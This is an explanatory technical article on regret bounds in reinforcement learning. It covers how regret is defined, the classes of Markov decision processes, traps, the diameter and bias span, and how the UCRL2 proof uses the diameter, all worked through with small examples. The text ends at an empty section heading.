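# Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning and What They Assume About the Environment

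## What a regret bound says

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error how to collect reward. The agent repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a reward from its environment. At first it does not know how the environment responds, so it has to try things, and some of them go badly. Regret measures how much reward the agent loses through this ignorance. It is the reward a well-informed agent would have collected minus the reward the learner collected. A regret bound is a theorem that puts an upper limit on regret. Researchers use these bounds to show that an algorithm learns. Each bound holds only for environments with particular properties.

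### An agent, an environment and a bicycle

Suppose a commuter has a bicycle that is in one of two states each morning, sound or worn. The commuter chooses between two actions, riding to work or leaving the bicycle at a repair shop and taking the bus. Rewards range from 0 to 1 and measure how good the journey was. Riding a sound bicycle earns 1, riding a worn one earns 0.4, and taking the bus earns 0.2. Each ride on a sound bicycle wears it out with probability 1/10, and a worn bicycle stays worn until it has spent a day at the shop. The commuter can see the bicycle's state but starts out knowing none of these numbers.

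This is a small Markov decision process (MDP), an environment in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The best policy is to ride while the bicycle is sound and visit the shop as soon as it is worn. This gives an average of ten good days followed by one day on the bus, for an average reward of (10 × 1 + 0.2)/11 = 0.927 per day. A commuter who never discovers the shop ends up averaging 0.4 per day.

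Many environments are not MDPs. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore et al., 2016), the next observation and reward can depend on everything the agent has done and seen, and so can the policy. A repair shop that refuses anyone who has ever cancelled on it is such an environment, unless the state records cancellations.

### Regret over T steps and over a discounted lifetime

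The most direct definition takes the highest expected total reward that any policy could collect in the environment over T steps and subtracts the agent's expected total. Leike and colleagues use this one, and it can never be negative. For MDPs a slightly different benchmark is more convenient. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, write ρ* for the optimal average reward per step and define

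Regret(T) = T·ρ* − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T).

Over 110 days the bicycle benchmark comes to 102, so a newcomer who collected 85 has a regret of 17. This version can dip below zero: after a single ride on a sound bicycle it stands at 0.927 − 1 = −0.073. The discrepancy is harmless. As Jaksch and colleagues note, the best achievable expected total differs from T·ρ* by at most a constant multiple of the diameter D, the largest expected number of steps needed to get from one state to another by the fastest policy. (For the bicycle D is 10, because wearing it out takes ten rides on average.)

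Regret includes the reward lost during learning. If the commuter rides a worn bicycle for a year before discovering the shop, the regret is about 190 even though the final policy is optimal.

The discounted version gives later rewards less weight. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's utility as

(1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …),

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Regret is then the largest expected utility that any policy can reach minus the expected utility of the agent's policy. The factor 1 − γ in front makes the weights add up to 1, so both utility and regret stay between 0 and 1.

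Discounting can also be pictured as an undiscounted episode that ends with probability 1 − γ after every step. The chance that the agent is still running at step n is γⁿ, which is the relative weight that discounting gives to that step. The expected length of the episode is 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 10,000 for γ = 0.9999. If an agent with γ = 0.99 spends its first 100 steps exploring, those steps account for 63% of the total weight.

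### What "asymptotic" means, and what it leaves out

An asymptotic guarantee describes regret either as T grows without end or as γ tends to 1. In the undiscounted case, the aim is sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than T. Bartlett and Tewari explain in *REGAL* that the agent's average reward then converges to the optimal average reward, which nobody can compute without knowing the MDP. In the discounted case, the aim is regret that tends to zero as γ tends to 1. The agent may use a different policy for each γ, since someone with 10,000 days ahead has time for more experiments than someone with 100. If γ stays fixed, a mistake on the first day keeps its full weight forever, so there is no reason to expect the regret to vanish.

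Dividing normalized discounted regret by 1 − γ converts it to the total loss over a lifespan. For example, Kosoy proves a normalized bound that scales as (1 − γ)^(1/4) for agents that may consult an advisor. Over a lifespan of 10,000 steps, this bounds the loss at 0.1 per step, or 1,000 in total, ignoring constants.

How fast regret grows matters a great deal in practice. The table shows regret under three growth laws, treated as exact formulas, with natural logarithms and no constant factors except 1/10 in the linear case.

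| Regret grows like | Total at T = 10,000 | Loss per step | Total at T = 1,000,000 | Loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log T | 9.2 | 0.0009 | 13.8 | 0.000014 |
| √T | 100 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| T/10 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 0.1 |

If regret grows linearly, the agent's average regret per step is the same after a million steps as after ten thousand, which means the agent has stopped improving or was never able to improve.

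Real theorems do have constants in front, though, and these can swallow the whole guarantee. Jaksch and colleagues study an algorithm called UCRL2, which acts as if the most favourable MDP compatible with its data were the true one. In an MDP with S states and A actions they bound its regret, with probability at least 1 − δ, by

34·D·S·√(A·T·log(T/δ)).

For the bicycle (S = 2, A = 2, D = 10) with δ = 0.05 and T = 10,000, the bound is about 336,000, more than thirty times the largest possible loss over 10,000 steps with rewards between 0 and 1. It drops below T only after about 18 million days, or 50,000 years. UCRL2 would surely learn to handle two states and two actions faster than that, but the theorem does not prove it, and a reader who sees only "√T" would not guess how loose the bound is. Bartlett and Tewari make a related complaint about purely asymptotic results, which they call "of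 limited value", and therefore want bounds for finite T.

### Worst case, one environment, or an average

A regret bound applies to a hypothesis class, which is the set of environments that the agent considers possible. The UCRL2 bound is a worst-case bound over such a class, so one formula covers every MDP with the given S, A and D. Jaksch and colleagues also show that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. For any algorithm, when S, A, D and T are large enough, there is an MDP with that S, A and D on which the expected regret is at least 0.015·√(DSAT).

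Other bounds are specific to one environment and contain quantities that only someone who knows the environment could calculate. The usual one is the gap g, the difference in average reward between the best policy and the next best. For the bicycle, g is 0.927 − 0.4 = 0.527. Jaksch and colleagues use the gap to bound the expected regret of the same algorithm by a term proportional to D²S²A·log(T)/g, plus terms that depend on the MDP but not on T. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) studies the constant that governs the logarithmic growth of regret in each individual MDP where some policy leads from any state to any other. That constant is at most 16 times the number of state–action pairs, times D³, divided by the squared gap.

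A log T upper bound and a √T lower bound can both hold for the same class of MDPs because the constant in the log T bound grows without limit as the gap shrinks, and the class contains MDPs with arbitrarily small gaps. Each MDP eventually has logarithmic regret, but no single constant makes the log T bound hold for the whole class.

A Bayesian bound limits the average regret over a prior, which is the probability the agent assigns beforehand to each environment in the class. For a fixed γ, this is weaker than a worst-case bound. Kosoy's theorem, for instance, bounds the average over N equally likely hypotheses. Since regret is never negative, the regret under any single hypothesis is at most N times the average, so the theorem also gives a worst-case bound that is N times larger.

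Under mild conditions, the distinction disappears in the limit. If the class is countable (its members can be put in a numbered list) and the prior gives every member a positive probability, then Bayesian regret tends to zero as γ tends to 1 exactly when regret tends to zero in every member. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an explanatory post, gives a short proof. In one direction, an environment with prior probability w contributes w times its regret to the average, so its regret is at most the Bayesian regret divided by w. In the other direction, for any ε > 0, finitely many environments carry all but ε/2 of the prior, and for γ close enough to 1 each of these has regret below ε/2. The rest contribute at most ε/2 because normalized regret never exceeds 1, so the average is below ε.

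The proof also shows that the equivalence guarantees little about how fast regret falls. If the true environment has a prior probability of one in a million, its regret may be a million times the Bayesian regret, capped at 1, and the agent could need an extremely long lifetime before this bound drops below 1. The argument also fails for uncountable classes, where a prior typically gives each environment probability zero.

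### Learnable classes and realizability

A hypothesis class is learnable if a single family of policies, with one policy for each γ, has regret that tends to zero in every environment in the class. The family must be the same for all of them because the agent does not know which environment it is in. The requirement is trivial for a single known environment.

Many classes of environments are learnable. One example is any set of bandits, which are environments where each outcome depends only on the action just taken. The agent can usually play the action with the best record so far and try the others less and less often. According to a theorem in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a countable class is learnable if every finite subset of it is. The environments can be put in a list, and as the agent's lifespan grows, it switches to policies made for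 longer initial stretches of that list.

Learnability concerns only environments inside the class. Realizability is the separate assumption that the true environment is one of them. Leike and colleagues make this assumption explicitly by positing a countable class large enough to contain the true environment, such as the class of all computable environments. Realizability is hard to believe for an agent in the real world, and the explanatory post gives two reasons. First, an agent cannot hold a full model of a world bigger than itself. Second, if the world contains the agent, the model would have to contain the agent's own model, so the agent could do the opposite of whatever the model predicts. Once realizability fails, a regret bound no longer applies to the true environment. A policy can have tiny regret throughout the class and still lose reward indefinitely on a pattern of observations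 that every environment in the class makes extremely improbable.

### The smallest class that nobody can learn

Two environments are enough to defeat every policy. There are two actions, a and b, and only the first choice matters:

| | First action a | First action b |
|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | reward 1 forever | reward 0 forever |
| Environment 2 | reward 0 forever | reward 1 forever |

An agent that knew its environment would earn 1 at every step. Let p be the probability that the learner starts with a. Its expected reward per step is p in Environment 1 and 1 − p in Environment 2, so its average regret is 1 − p in the first and p in the second. These regrets add up to 1, so every policy has an average regret of at least 1/2 in one of the environments. Tossing a fair coin attains this minimum, with an average regret of 1/2 in both. The calculation is the same for every T and every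 γ. Over 10,000 steps, for example, every policy has an expected regret of at least 5,000 in one of the environments.

Adding a prior does not make the class learnable. If Environment 1 has prior probability w, the Bayesian regret is w(1 − p) + (1 − w)p. Its minimum over p is the smaller of w and 1 − w, which is a fixed positive number, as the equivalence above requires for a class that is not learnable.

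The agent learns with certainty which environment it is in from its first reward, but by then the information is useless. More data, better statistics or a longer life would not change the result. For this reason, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) uses the same construction, under the name "Heaven or Hell", to argue that online learning in MDPs needs some further assumption. An untried action may lead to paradise or disaster, so the agent can neither ignore it nor risk taking it.

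The state with reward 0 forever is a trap, which is a state the agent can reach by mistake and from which it cannot regain the lost future value. Kosoy defines this precisely using the best value attainable from each state as γ tends to 1. An action avoids traps if it does not lower that limiting value. In the example, the wrong first action lowers it from 1 to 0.

An ordinary mistake does not meet this test. Having a worn bicycle instead of a sound one lowers a commuter's total reward by 0.73, roughly the loss from taking the bus for one day, and over a long life the effect on the daily average approaches zero. MDP theory calls the largest such difference in total reward the bias span. Now suppose a thief takes the bicycle if the commuter ever leaves it unlocked, and it can't be replaced. The limiting value then drops from 0.927 to 0.2, the value of taking the bus every day, and regret grows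 by 0.727 every day from then on.

An environment can contain traps only if it has states, or at least if past actions affect what happens later. A bandit with rewards between 0 and 1 has no traps, because one bad pull reduces the total reward by at most 1. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) removes the lower limit on rewards, so a single action can cause an arbitrarily large loss even when it has no effect on later steps. The convention that rewards lie in [0,1] therefore rules out this kind of catastrophe.

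### Why resets make the difficulty go away

Many regret bounds apply to settings where time is divided into episodes of H steps and the agent returns to its starting state after each one. If H = 10 and the agent takes 10,000 steps in either of the two environments, it has 1,000 episodes. The agent starts the first episode with a. If the reward is 0, it starts every later episode with b, so the reset limits its total regret to H, which is 10. Its average regret per step is then at most 0.001, whereas without resets it was at least 1/2 for every policy.

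The assumption that the environment resets to the same starting position fits a board game or a simulator, but not a surgical robot. *Learning When Not to Learn* observes that bounds for MDPs typically assume either such resets or that the agent can reach any state from any other, and that neither assumption holds where one action can be catastrophic.

Some episodic results avoid physical resets by changing the definition of regret. As Kosoy describes, they compare the agent in each episode with a policy that is optimal for that episode only, starting from wherever the agent's earlier behaviour has led. An agent that fell into a trap in episode 1 has zero regret from episode 2 onwards, because the comparison policy also starts in the trap and can do no better. The agent's total regret can therefore be sublinear even if it never escapes.

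### Checking a bound before relying on it

Regret compares a learner's reward with a benchmark, and several benchmarks are in use. The comparison policy may run from the start, or it may take over in the states that the learner has already reached. Jaksch and colleagues show how much these two measures can differ. With a discount factor of γ = 0, a policy that always takes the largest immediate reward has zero regret along its own path, even if it never moves to the states where the large rewards are. Plaut and colleagues warn of the same problem where errors are permanent. Their own benchmark is a mentor whom the agent can consult, so low regret only means doing about as well as the mentor, who may be mediocre. For infra-Bayesian agents, whose hypotheses leave part of the environment undetermined, the benchmark is the reward that an agent could guarantee in the worst case a hypothesis allows.

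The agent must also be able to recover from its mistakes, unless resets bring it back or the theorem assumes outside help or prior knowledge that keeps it from making fatal ones. Without any of these conditions, a sublinear guarantee over a broad class of environments almost certainly uses some other benchmark. Bartlett and Tewari explain that in an arbitrary MDP the agent may start in a state from which it can never reach the good rewards.

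MDP regret bounds assume realizability, which means that the true environment is one of the MDPs with the stated states and actions. This assumption is easy to overlook because no one lists the hypotheses and the formula for the bound doesn't show it. If rain makes the commuter's bicycle wear out faster, and wet days come in long spells, then the state must include more than whether the bicycle is sound or worn. With only those two states, the commuter's environment is outside the class and the UCRL2 bound no longer applies.

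Finally, the environment must not adapt to the learner in ways the theorem excludes. Jaksch and colleagues cite work on MDPs whose rewards change over time, showing that sublinear regret against the best fixed policy is possible if the sequence of rewards is set in advance, but that an opponent who chooses rewards in response to the learner's history can force linear regret. Such an opponent still reacts only to what the agent has done. A rival who has read the agent's code can react to the policy itself, including the probabilities behind a choice and the actions the agent would have taken in situations that never arose. A bound proved for environments defined as functions of histories and actions does not cover such a rival.

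## How to tell which class an environment belongs to

The UCRL2 bound contains the diameter D. If no policy leads from some state to some other state, D is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. Whether this happens depends only on which transitions are possible, and researchers sort finite MDPs into classes on that basis. Small successive changes to a single example are enough to produce an MDP in each class.

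### Two states and four policies

An agent is in one of two states, Low and High. Each step in Low gives a reward of 0, and each step in High gives a reward of 1. In either state the agent can stay, which always works, or try to move to the other state, which succeeds with probability 0.1. An agent that keeps trying to move needs ten attempts on average, so D = 10. The best policy is to try to move in Low and stay in High, and its long-run average reward ρ* is 1.

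The transition graph of an MDP has a dot for each state and an arrow from one state to another if at least one action has a nonzero probability of causing that transition. Here there is an arrow each way.

A stationary policy is a fixed rule that selects actions based only on the current state. Under such a policy, some states may be transient, meaning the agent eventually leaves them for good. The remaining states form one or more recurrent classes. Once the agent enters a recurrent class, it never leaves and keeps returning to every state in it. Of the example's four deterministic stationary policies, three have one recurrent class. The fourth, "always stay", has two, {Low} and {High}, because the agent remains in the state where it starts.

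### From ergodic to general

An MDP is **ergodic** if every stationary policy visits every state again and again. "Always stay" violates this, but a small chance of slipping makes the MDP ergodic. If an agent that tries to stay slips into the other state with probability 0.01, even "always stay" switches states every 100 steps on average. In an ergodic MDP, the agent can follow any policy without losing access to any state, though a bad policy still earns less reward while the agent follows it.

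An MDP is **unichain** if every deterministic stationary policy has exactly one recurrent class, with or without transient states. Removing the slip again and deleting the "stay" action in Low gives an example. The agent can settle in High and never see Low again, so the MDP is not ergodic, but the agent cannot get stuck anywhere else. In a unichain MDP, each stationary policy's long-run average reward is the same from every starting state.

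The original example, with "stay" available in both states, is **communicating** because for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. The agent can undo any mistake in at most D steps on average, but only if it chooses actions that lead back. Saber, Pesquerel and colleagues note in *Logarithmic regret in communicating MDPs* that the best average reward in such an MDP does not depend on the starting state, while the average reward of a poor policy may. For example, "always stay" earns 1 per step from High and 0 from Low. A visit to Low therefore does no lasting harm unless the agent stays there.

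If we now add a state called Start, which has a reward of 0 and where every action leads to Low, D becomes infinite because no policy leads back to Start. But the agent loses nothing by leaving Start, because no policy could have kept it there. This MDP is **weakly communicating**, meaning that it consists of a communicating set that no action leaves, plus states that are transient under every policy. Some results apply to this class almost unchanged. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026), which bounds the number of samples needed to find a good policy, replaces D with the diameter of the communicating part, which is still 10 here.

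A **general** or multichain MDP satisfies none of these conditions. The example becomes one if we add a state called Pit, which gives a reward of 0 and which no action leaves, and an action "jump" that leads there from Low or High. After one jump, the agent loses 1 in reward per step forever, so Pit is a trap and the agent must never try jumping. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes how to split an MDP like this into communicating parts and transient states.

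Whether Pit is a trap depends on the rewards as well as the graph. If Pit gave a reward of 1 per step, jumping would be as good as any other choice. *NP-Hardness of checking the unichain condition in average cost MDPs* (Tsitsiklis, 2007) proves that if an MDP is weakly communicating, the best average reward is the same from every starting state, whatever the rewards are. If it is not, the best average reward depends on the starting state for a non-negligible share of all possible rewards. Declaring a general MDP safe therefore requires knowing its rewards too.

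Ergodic MDPs are both unichain and communicating, and all of these are weakly communicating. Neither the unichain class nor the communicating class contains the other, and *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012) lists them as separate branches. The original example is communicating but not unichain, while the slipping version with Start added is unichain but not communicating.

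### Checking the graph

To test whether an MDP is communicating, one can pick any state and search forwards and then backwards from it along the possible transitions. The MDP is communicating if both searches reach every state.

The tests for ergodic and weakly communicating MDPs need one more tool, which Feinberg and Yang, in *Polynomial Classification Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes*, supply. It finds the states from which some policy can avoid a given target set forever:

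1. In every state outside the target set, strike out each action that has any chance of leading into the set.
2. Add to the set every state that has no actions left.
3. Repeat until nothing changes. From the states still outside, the agent can avoid the target.

An MDP is ergodic if, whichever state is the target, this procedure absorbs all the others. In the original example, with High as the target, the procedure removes "move" from Low but leaves "stay", so the test fails. With the slip, it removes both actions from Low and the test succeeds.

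An MDP is weakly communicating if it has a set of states that no action leaves, every state in the set can be reached from every other, and every policy eventually enters the set from any state outside it. With Start added, the set is {Low, High}, and Start moves into it on the first step. With Pit added, the set is {Pit}, but a policy can choose "stay" in Low or High forever, so the MDP is not weakly communicating.

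The unichain condition is much harder to check, although it lies between two conditions that are easy to check. It must hold for every deterministic policy, and there are up to A^S of these, or about 200 trillion for 30 states and 3 actions. Tsitsiklis shows that checking it is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also solve a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

The graph of possible transitions does not contain enough information to tell whether a policy can have two recurrent classes. Feinberg and Yang construct two MDPs with the same graph, in which four states have three actions each and arrows lead from each state to all the others. In the first MDP, each action leads to one particular state with certainty, so a policy can alternate between states 1 and 2 or between states 3 and 4, depending on where it starts. This policy has two recurrent classes. In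 the second, each action leads to one of two other states with equal probability. Every recurrent class then contains at least three states, so no policy can have two recurrent classes with only four states.

The unichain condition is easy to check in some special cases. If all transitions are deterministic, the MDP is unichain when every two cycles in its graph share a state. If some state is recurrent under every policy, the elimination procedure with that state as the target determines whether the MDP is unichain. Otherwise it usually makes sense to check the weakly communicating condition instead, since it is easy to check and covers more MDPs. Tsitsiklis considers it the natural condition for asking whether the best average reward depends on the starting state, and thinks the unichain condition is mainly useful in problems with constraints on long-run costs.

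### "Ergodic" means several things

Some authors call an MDP ergodic if some policy leads from any state to any other, which is the communicating condition. Bartlett and Tewari require every policy to have a single recurrent class, but they paraphrase this as the possibility of reaching any state from any other. The two conditions are not equivalent, since the original two-state example satisfies the paraphrase but not the requirement.

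*Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) uses a stricter definition of ergodic, which also requires that the agent's visits to a state not follow a fixed period. In a two-state MDP where every action moves the agent to the other state, every policy keeps visiting both states, but it visits each one on alternate steps, so the MDP is not ergodic under this definition. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) notes that ergodic theory, the branch of mathematics, does not have this extra requirement.

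The meanings of other labels also vary between papers. Ortner's *A Short Note on Stationary Distributions of Unichain Markov Decision Processes* uses "unichain" for MDPs in which every policy can reach every state from every other. Feinberg and Yang call every MDP that is not unichain "multichain", which puts the harmless original example in the same class as the one with Pit. It is safer to check whether the theorem's condition must hold for every policy or only for some policy than to rely on the label.

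### Mixing time, diameter and bias span

Within a class, regret bounds still need a number for how hard an MDP is to get around in. Three are common.

**Mixing time** measures how long the agent's starting state matters. Under a fixed policy in an ergodic MDP without periodic behaviour, the probabilities of being in each state converge to a stationary distribution. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning via Markov Chain Concentration* (Ortner, 2020) defines the policy's mixing time as the number of steps until, from every starting state, the probability of being in any given set of states is within 1/4 of its stationary value. The mixing time of the MDP is the largest mixing time over all policies.

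The worst-case mixing time is sensitive to policies that nobody would want to use. In the slipping example, "always stay" is the slowest policy to mix and takes 35 steps. If the slip probability falls from 0.01 to 0.001, it takes 347 steps. Without slips, it never mixes. The diameter D is 10 in all three cases, because an agent can still cross over by using "move".

Some older work uses a different mixing time, the number of steps until an optimal policy's average reward is within ε of ρ*. Jaksch and colleagues object that this number can be about D/ε. In the original example, an optimal agent that starts in Low loses 10 units of reward on the way to High, so its average takes about 1,000 steps to come within 0.01 of ρ*.

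Diameter removes the dependence on bad policies, but it doesn't account for rewards. The time it takes to reach a worthless state matters as much as the time it takes to reach a good one.

**Bias span** takes rewards into account. It comes from the optimality equation, which holds in every state s of a weakly communicating MDP:

ρ* + h(s) = max over actions of (reward + expected h of the next state).

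The bias h(s) measures how good s is as a starting point. Adding the same constant to every h(s) changes nothing, so only differences matter. The bias span sp(h*) is the largest difference in h* between two states.

In the original example, ρ* = 1 and one can set h(High) = 0. The best action in Low is to move, which gives

1 + h(Low) = 0 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × h(Low),

and therefore h(Low) = −10. (Staying in Low would make the right-hand side −10 instead of −9, so moving is indeed better.) The span is 10, which is what the agent loses by waiting ten steps on average at 0 instead of 1. If Low pays 0.8 instead of 0, the same calculation gives h(Low) = −2. Reaching High still takes ten attempts, but each of them now costs only 0.2.

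The span can never exceed D when rewards lie in [0,1]. Bartlett and Tewari prove this by comparing optimal rewards over longer and longer horizons, and the optimality equation gives a shorter route. Since the equation takes the maximum over actions, every single action satisfies

h(s) ≥ reward − ρ* + expected h of the next state.

Suppose the agent travels from a bad state b to a good state g by the fastest policy. Applying the inequality at every step of the journey and adding up gives

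h(b) ≥ h(g) + expected sum of (reward − ρ*) along the way.

Rewards are never negative, so each step contributes at least −ρ*. The journey takes at most D steps on average, so h(g) − h(b) ≤ ρ*·D ≤ D, because ρ* ≤ 1. If no reward is below 0.8, each step contributes at least 0.8 − ρ*, which is no lower than −0.2, so the limit in the second version of the example is 0.2 × 10 = 2.

The span can be much smaller than the diameter. For the commuter's bicycle, the span is 0.73 and the diameter is 10, because the diameter counts the slow change from sound to worn, which nobody needs to make. Bartlett and Tewari define a one-way diameter, the longest expected time needed to reach the state with the highest bias, and show that it lies between the two. For the bicycle it is 1, because the repair takes one day at the shop.

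With Start added, D is infinite, but the span is 11, because 1 is lost in the single step in Start, which earns 0, and another 10 are lost in Low. With Pit added, the equation has no solution, because it requires ρ* = 0 in Pit, while the "stay" action in High requires ρ* to be at least 1.

Bartlett and Tewari illustrate the difference between span and diameter with a two-state MDP in which the agent cannot return from the better state. This MDP does not strictly meet their own definition of weakly communicating, because one action lets the agent stay in the worse state forever. Their point about the span still holds, because the optimality equation has a solution anyway.

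An agent can still incur regret while learning when the span is small. If every state offers several actions with unknown rewards, all states can be equally good starting points, but the agent still has to find the best action. *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore replaces any span below 1 with 1 in its bounds.

### The agent does not have the graph

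All these tests assume that the possible transitions are known. A learning agent has only finite data, so it cannot distinguish an impossible transition from a very rare one.

*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric) isolates the problem in a family of MDPs with two states, x and y. In x, the agent can take a safe action that gives a reward of 1/2, or a risky action that gives no reward and leads to y with probability ε. In y, it can receive a reward of 1 per step. If ε is positive, however small, the agent should take the risky action until it reaches y, and D is 1/ε. If ε is 0, the risky action only loses reward, and D is infinite.

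Suppose 1,000 gambles have failed. A run of failures this long would occur about 5% of the time if ε were 0.003, and about 37% of the time if ε were 0.001. The agent may forgo 1/2 per step for the rest of its life if it stops gambling, but it may lose the same amount per step for nothing if it continues. More failures lower the largest plausible ε but never bring it to 0.

TUCRL, the algorithm that Fruit and colleagues propose, provisionally treats a transition to an unvisited state as impossible once it has tried the action more than about √(t/SA) times by step t. With two states and two actions, that is 500 tries after a million steps. Because the threshold rises with t, the algorithm later tries again. This compromise affects the regret rates it can achieve. TUCRL also assumes that the agent starts in a communicating part of the MDP.

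Traps are worse, because the agent can observe a transition into Pit only by making it. Even then, it would not know that it was in a trap, since it could also stay there for a long time if it had a tiny chance of escape.

For an agent with a limited lifespan, that difference hardly matters. If Pit had an exit that opened with probability one in a billion per step, the MDP would be communicating and Pit would formally not be a trap. But D would be about a billion, and an agent in Pit with a million steps left would almost certainly never get out. Knowing that an MDP is communicating is therefore little reassurance without an estimate of D or the span. The agent does not know these numbers in advance, and Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026) prove in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* that not knowing the span forces an algorithm to incur some regret it could otherwise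 avoid.

### Which tasks satisfy which assumption

Ergodicity is rare in tasks where actions affect later states, since it requires that the agent eventually reach every state under any policy, even one designed to avoid some of them. It is plausible where chance largely determines the states. For example, a website that chooses an advertisement for each visitor keeps receiving every type of visitor, whatever it showed the previous ones.

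Queues and warehouses are often unichain. Feinberg and Yang note that these systems typically have a state that recurs under every policy, such as an empty or a full buffer. If one day's demand can always exceed a shop's stock, the shop will run out now and then under any ordering policy, so empty stock is such a state.

Maintenance problems tend to satisfy only the weaker conditions. The commuter's bicycle is communicating but not unichain, because under a policy of taking it to the shop when it is sound and riding it when it is worn, it stays in whichever state it started in. *A Bi-Objective Markov Decision Process Design approach to redundancy allocation* (2025) proves that its model of a system with spare components is always weakly communicating, with one state that no policy can keep returning to, but that some configurations are not unichain.

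Simulated tasks often fail to be communicating because their designers list states that cannot occur. Fruit and colleagues count 100 unreachable states among the 500 in a standard taxi problem, whose designers combined every taxi position with every passenger position and destination. In Mountain Car, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, one listed state has the car at the left edge of the track moving right at speed, which would need a run-up from beyond the edge. These states can't harm the agent, but they misdirect the exploration of an algorithm that keeps trying to reach them. The relevant test is whether the states the agent can reach communicate with one another.

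Most physical tasks are general MDPs when described in enough detail, because they include irreversible events, such as a robot breaking, a patient dying or a customer leaving for good. Treating such a task as communicating is an approximation, reasonable only if these events are very unlikely under anything the learner might try, including its early experiments.

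## Worst-case bounds when every state can be reached

In a communicating MDP with diameter D, an agent can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average, so a single mistake loses at most about D in reward. UCRL2 uses this property without knowing D. Its only inputs are the set of states, the set of actions, and δ, the acceptable probability that its regret exceeds the bound. The proof of the bound uses the finite diameter at one point, and most later improvements change that part of the proof.

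### How UCRL2 chooses its actions

UCRL2 works in phases and follows one fixed policy throughout each phase. (Jaksch and colleagues call the phases episodes, but the environment does not reset between them.) A phase has four steps:

1. For every state and action, count how many times N the agent has taken that action in that state. Compute the average reward and how often each next state followed.
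2. Work out which MDPs are still plausible. At step t, a mean reward is plausible if it lies within √(7·log(2SAt/δ)/(2N)) of the observed average. Transition probabilities are plausible if their distances from the observed frequencies, added up over all next states, come to at most √(14·S·log(2At/δ)/N).
3. Among the plausible MDPs, find the one with the highest achievable average reward, and a policy that comes very close to achieving it.
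4. Follow this policy until the agent has taken some action in some state as often during this phase as in all earlier phases together. Then start a new phase.

In the two-state example, Low pays 0, High pays 1, and an attempt to move succeeds with probability 0.1. Suppose the agent has tried to leave Low 1,000 times in its first 10,000 steps and succeeded 100 times. With δ = 0.05, the distances in step 2 may add up to 0.62, so each of the two probabilities can shift by up to 0.31. Any success probability from 0 to 0.41 is therefore plausible, and UCRL2 plans as if it were 0.41. The range is this wide because it has to hold for all states, actions and steps at once. The probability that the true MDP is outside the plausible set at step t is at most δ/(15t⁶).

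Step 3 looks like a search through infinitely many MDPs, but a method called extended value iteration makes it manageable. It starts with u₀(s) = 0 for every state and repeats

uᵢ₊₁(s) = max over actions of (highest plausible reward + highest plausible expected uᵢ of the next state).

The number uᵢ(s) is the highest total reward an agent could expect in i steps from s if it could choose any plausible rewards and transition probabilities as well as its actions. To find the highest plausible expectation, the algorithm ranks the states by uᵢ and shifts as much probability as step 2 allows to the best one, taking it from the worst ones. It stops when the values of all states grow by nearly the same amount per round.

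UCRL2 explores by acting on the most favourable plausible MDP. If its policy earns as much as it would in that MDP, there is no regret. If the policy earns less, the agent collects data on the actions it overestimated, which narrows the plausible ranges for their rewards and transition probabilities.

The doubling rule in step 4 keeps the agent from changing its policy too often, since each change can waste the steps it has spent travelling towards a state. There are at most SA·log₂(8T/(SA)) phases in T steps, each with one policy, so in an environment with two states and two actions the agent uses at most 83 policies in a million steps.

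### Where the proof uses the diameter

Suppose the true MDP is among the plausible ones. With high probability, the phases in which it is not add at most √T to the regret. Let ρ̃ be the average reward of the chosen policy in the most favourable plausible MDP. Since UCRL2 maximises this average reward, ρ̃ is at least ρ*, apart from a small numerical error. Up to that error, the regret in a step is at most ρ̃ minus the reward earned, so it is enough to bound how much UCRL2 overestimates the average reward of its policy.

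When value iteration stops, the values grow by about ρ̃ per round. Write r̃ and p̃ for the reward and transition probabilities that UCRL2 assumes for its chosen action, r and p for the true ones, and p·u for the expected value of u in the next state. Then ρ̃ is approximately r̃ + p̃·u − u(s), and therefore

ρ̃ − r ≈ (r̃ − r) + (p̃ − p)·u + (p·u − u(s)).

The first bracket is the error in the reward, which shrinks as N grows. The second is the error in the transition probabilities, weighted by u. The third is the expected change in u from one step to the next in the true MDP. Over a phase, these changes largely cancel, leaving the difference in u between the first and last states plus random noise.

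All this is useful only if u does not vary too much between states, which the proof ensures by requiring a finite diameter D. Jaksch and colleagues show that the largest and smallest values of u differ by at most D, for the same reason that D bounds the bias span. An agent in a low-valued state can travel to a high-valued one, missing at most D in reward on the way, and then act as if it had started there. If no policy leads to the high-valued state, the agent cannot do this, and the difference has no bound.

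The rest is bookkeeping. Subtracting a constant from u puts all its values between −D/2 and D/2. The probabilities p̃ and p both lie within the range allowed in step 2, so the second bracket is at most

D·√(14·S·log(2AT/δ)/N).

The sum of 1/√N over all T steps is at most (√2 + 1)·√(SAT), and it is largest when the agent visits all SA state-action pairs equally often. Multiplying √(SAT) by D√S gives DS√(AT), and the other bracketed terms contribute less.

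The published constant of 34 is correct. With A = 2, the smallest number of actions that gives the learner a choice, the terms in the proof add up to about 33.5. Errors in the transition probabilities and rewards together contribute 25.5 of that total.

### How much regret no algorithm can avoid

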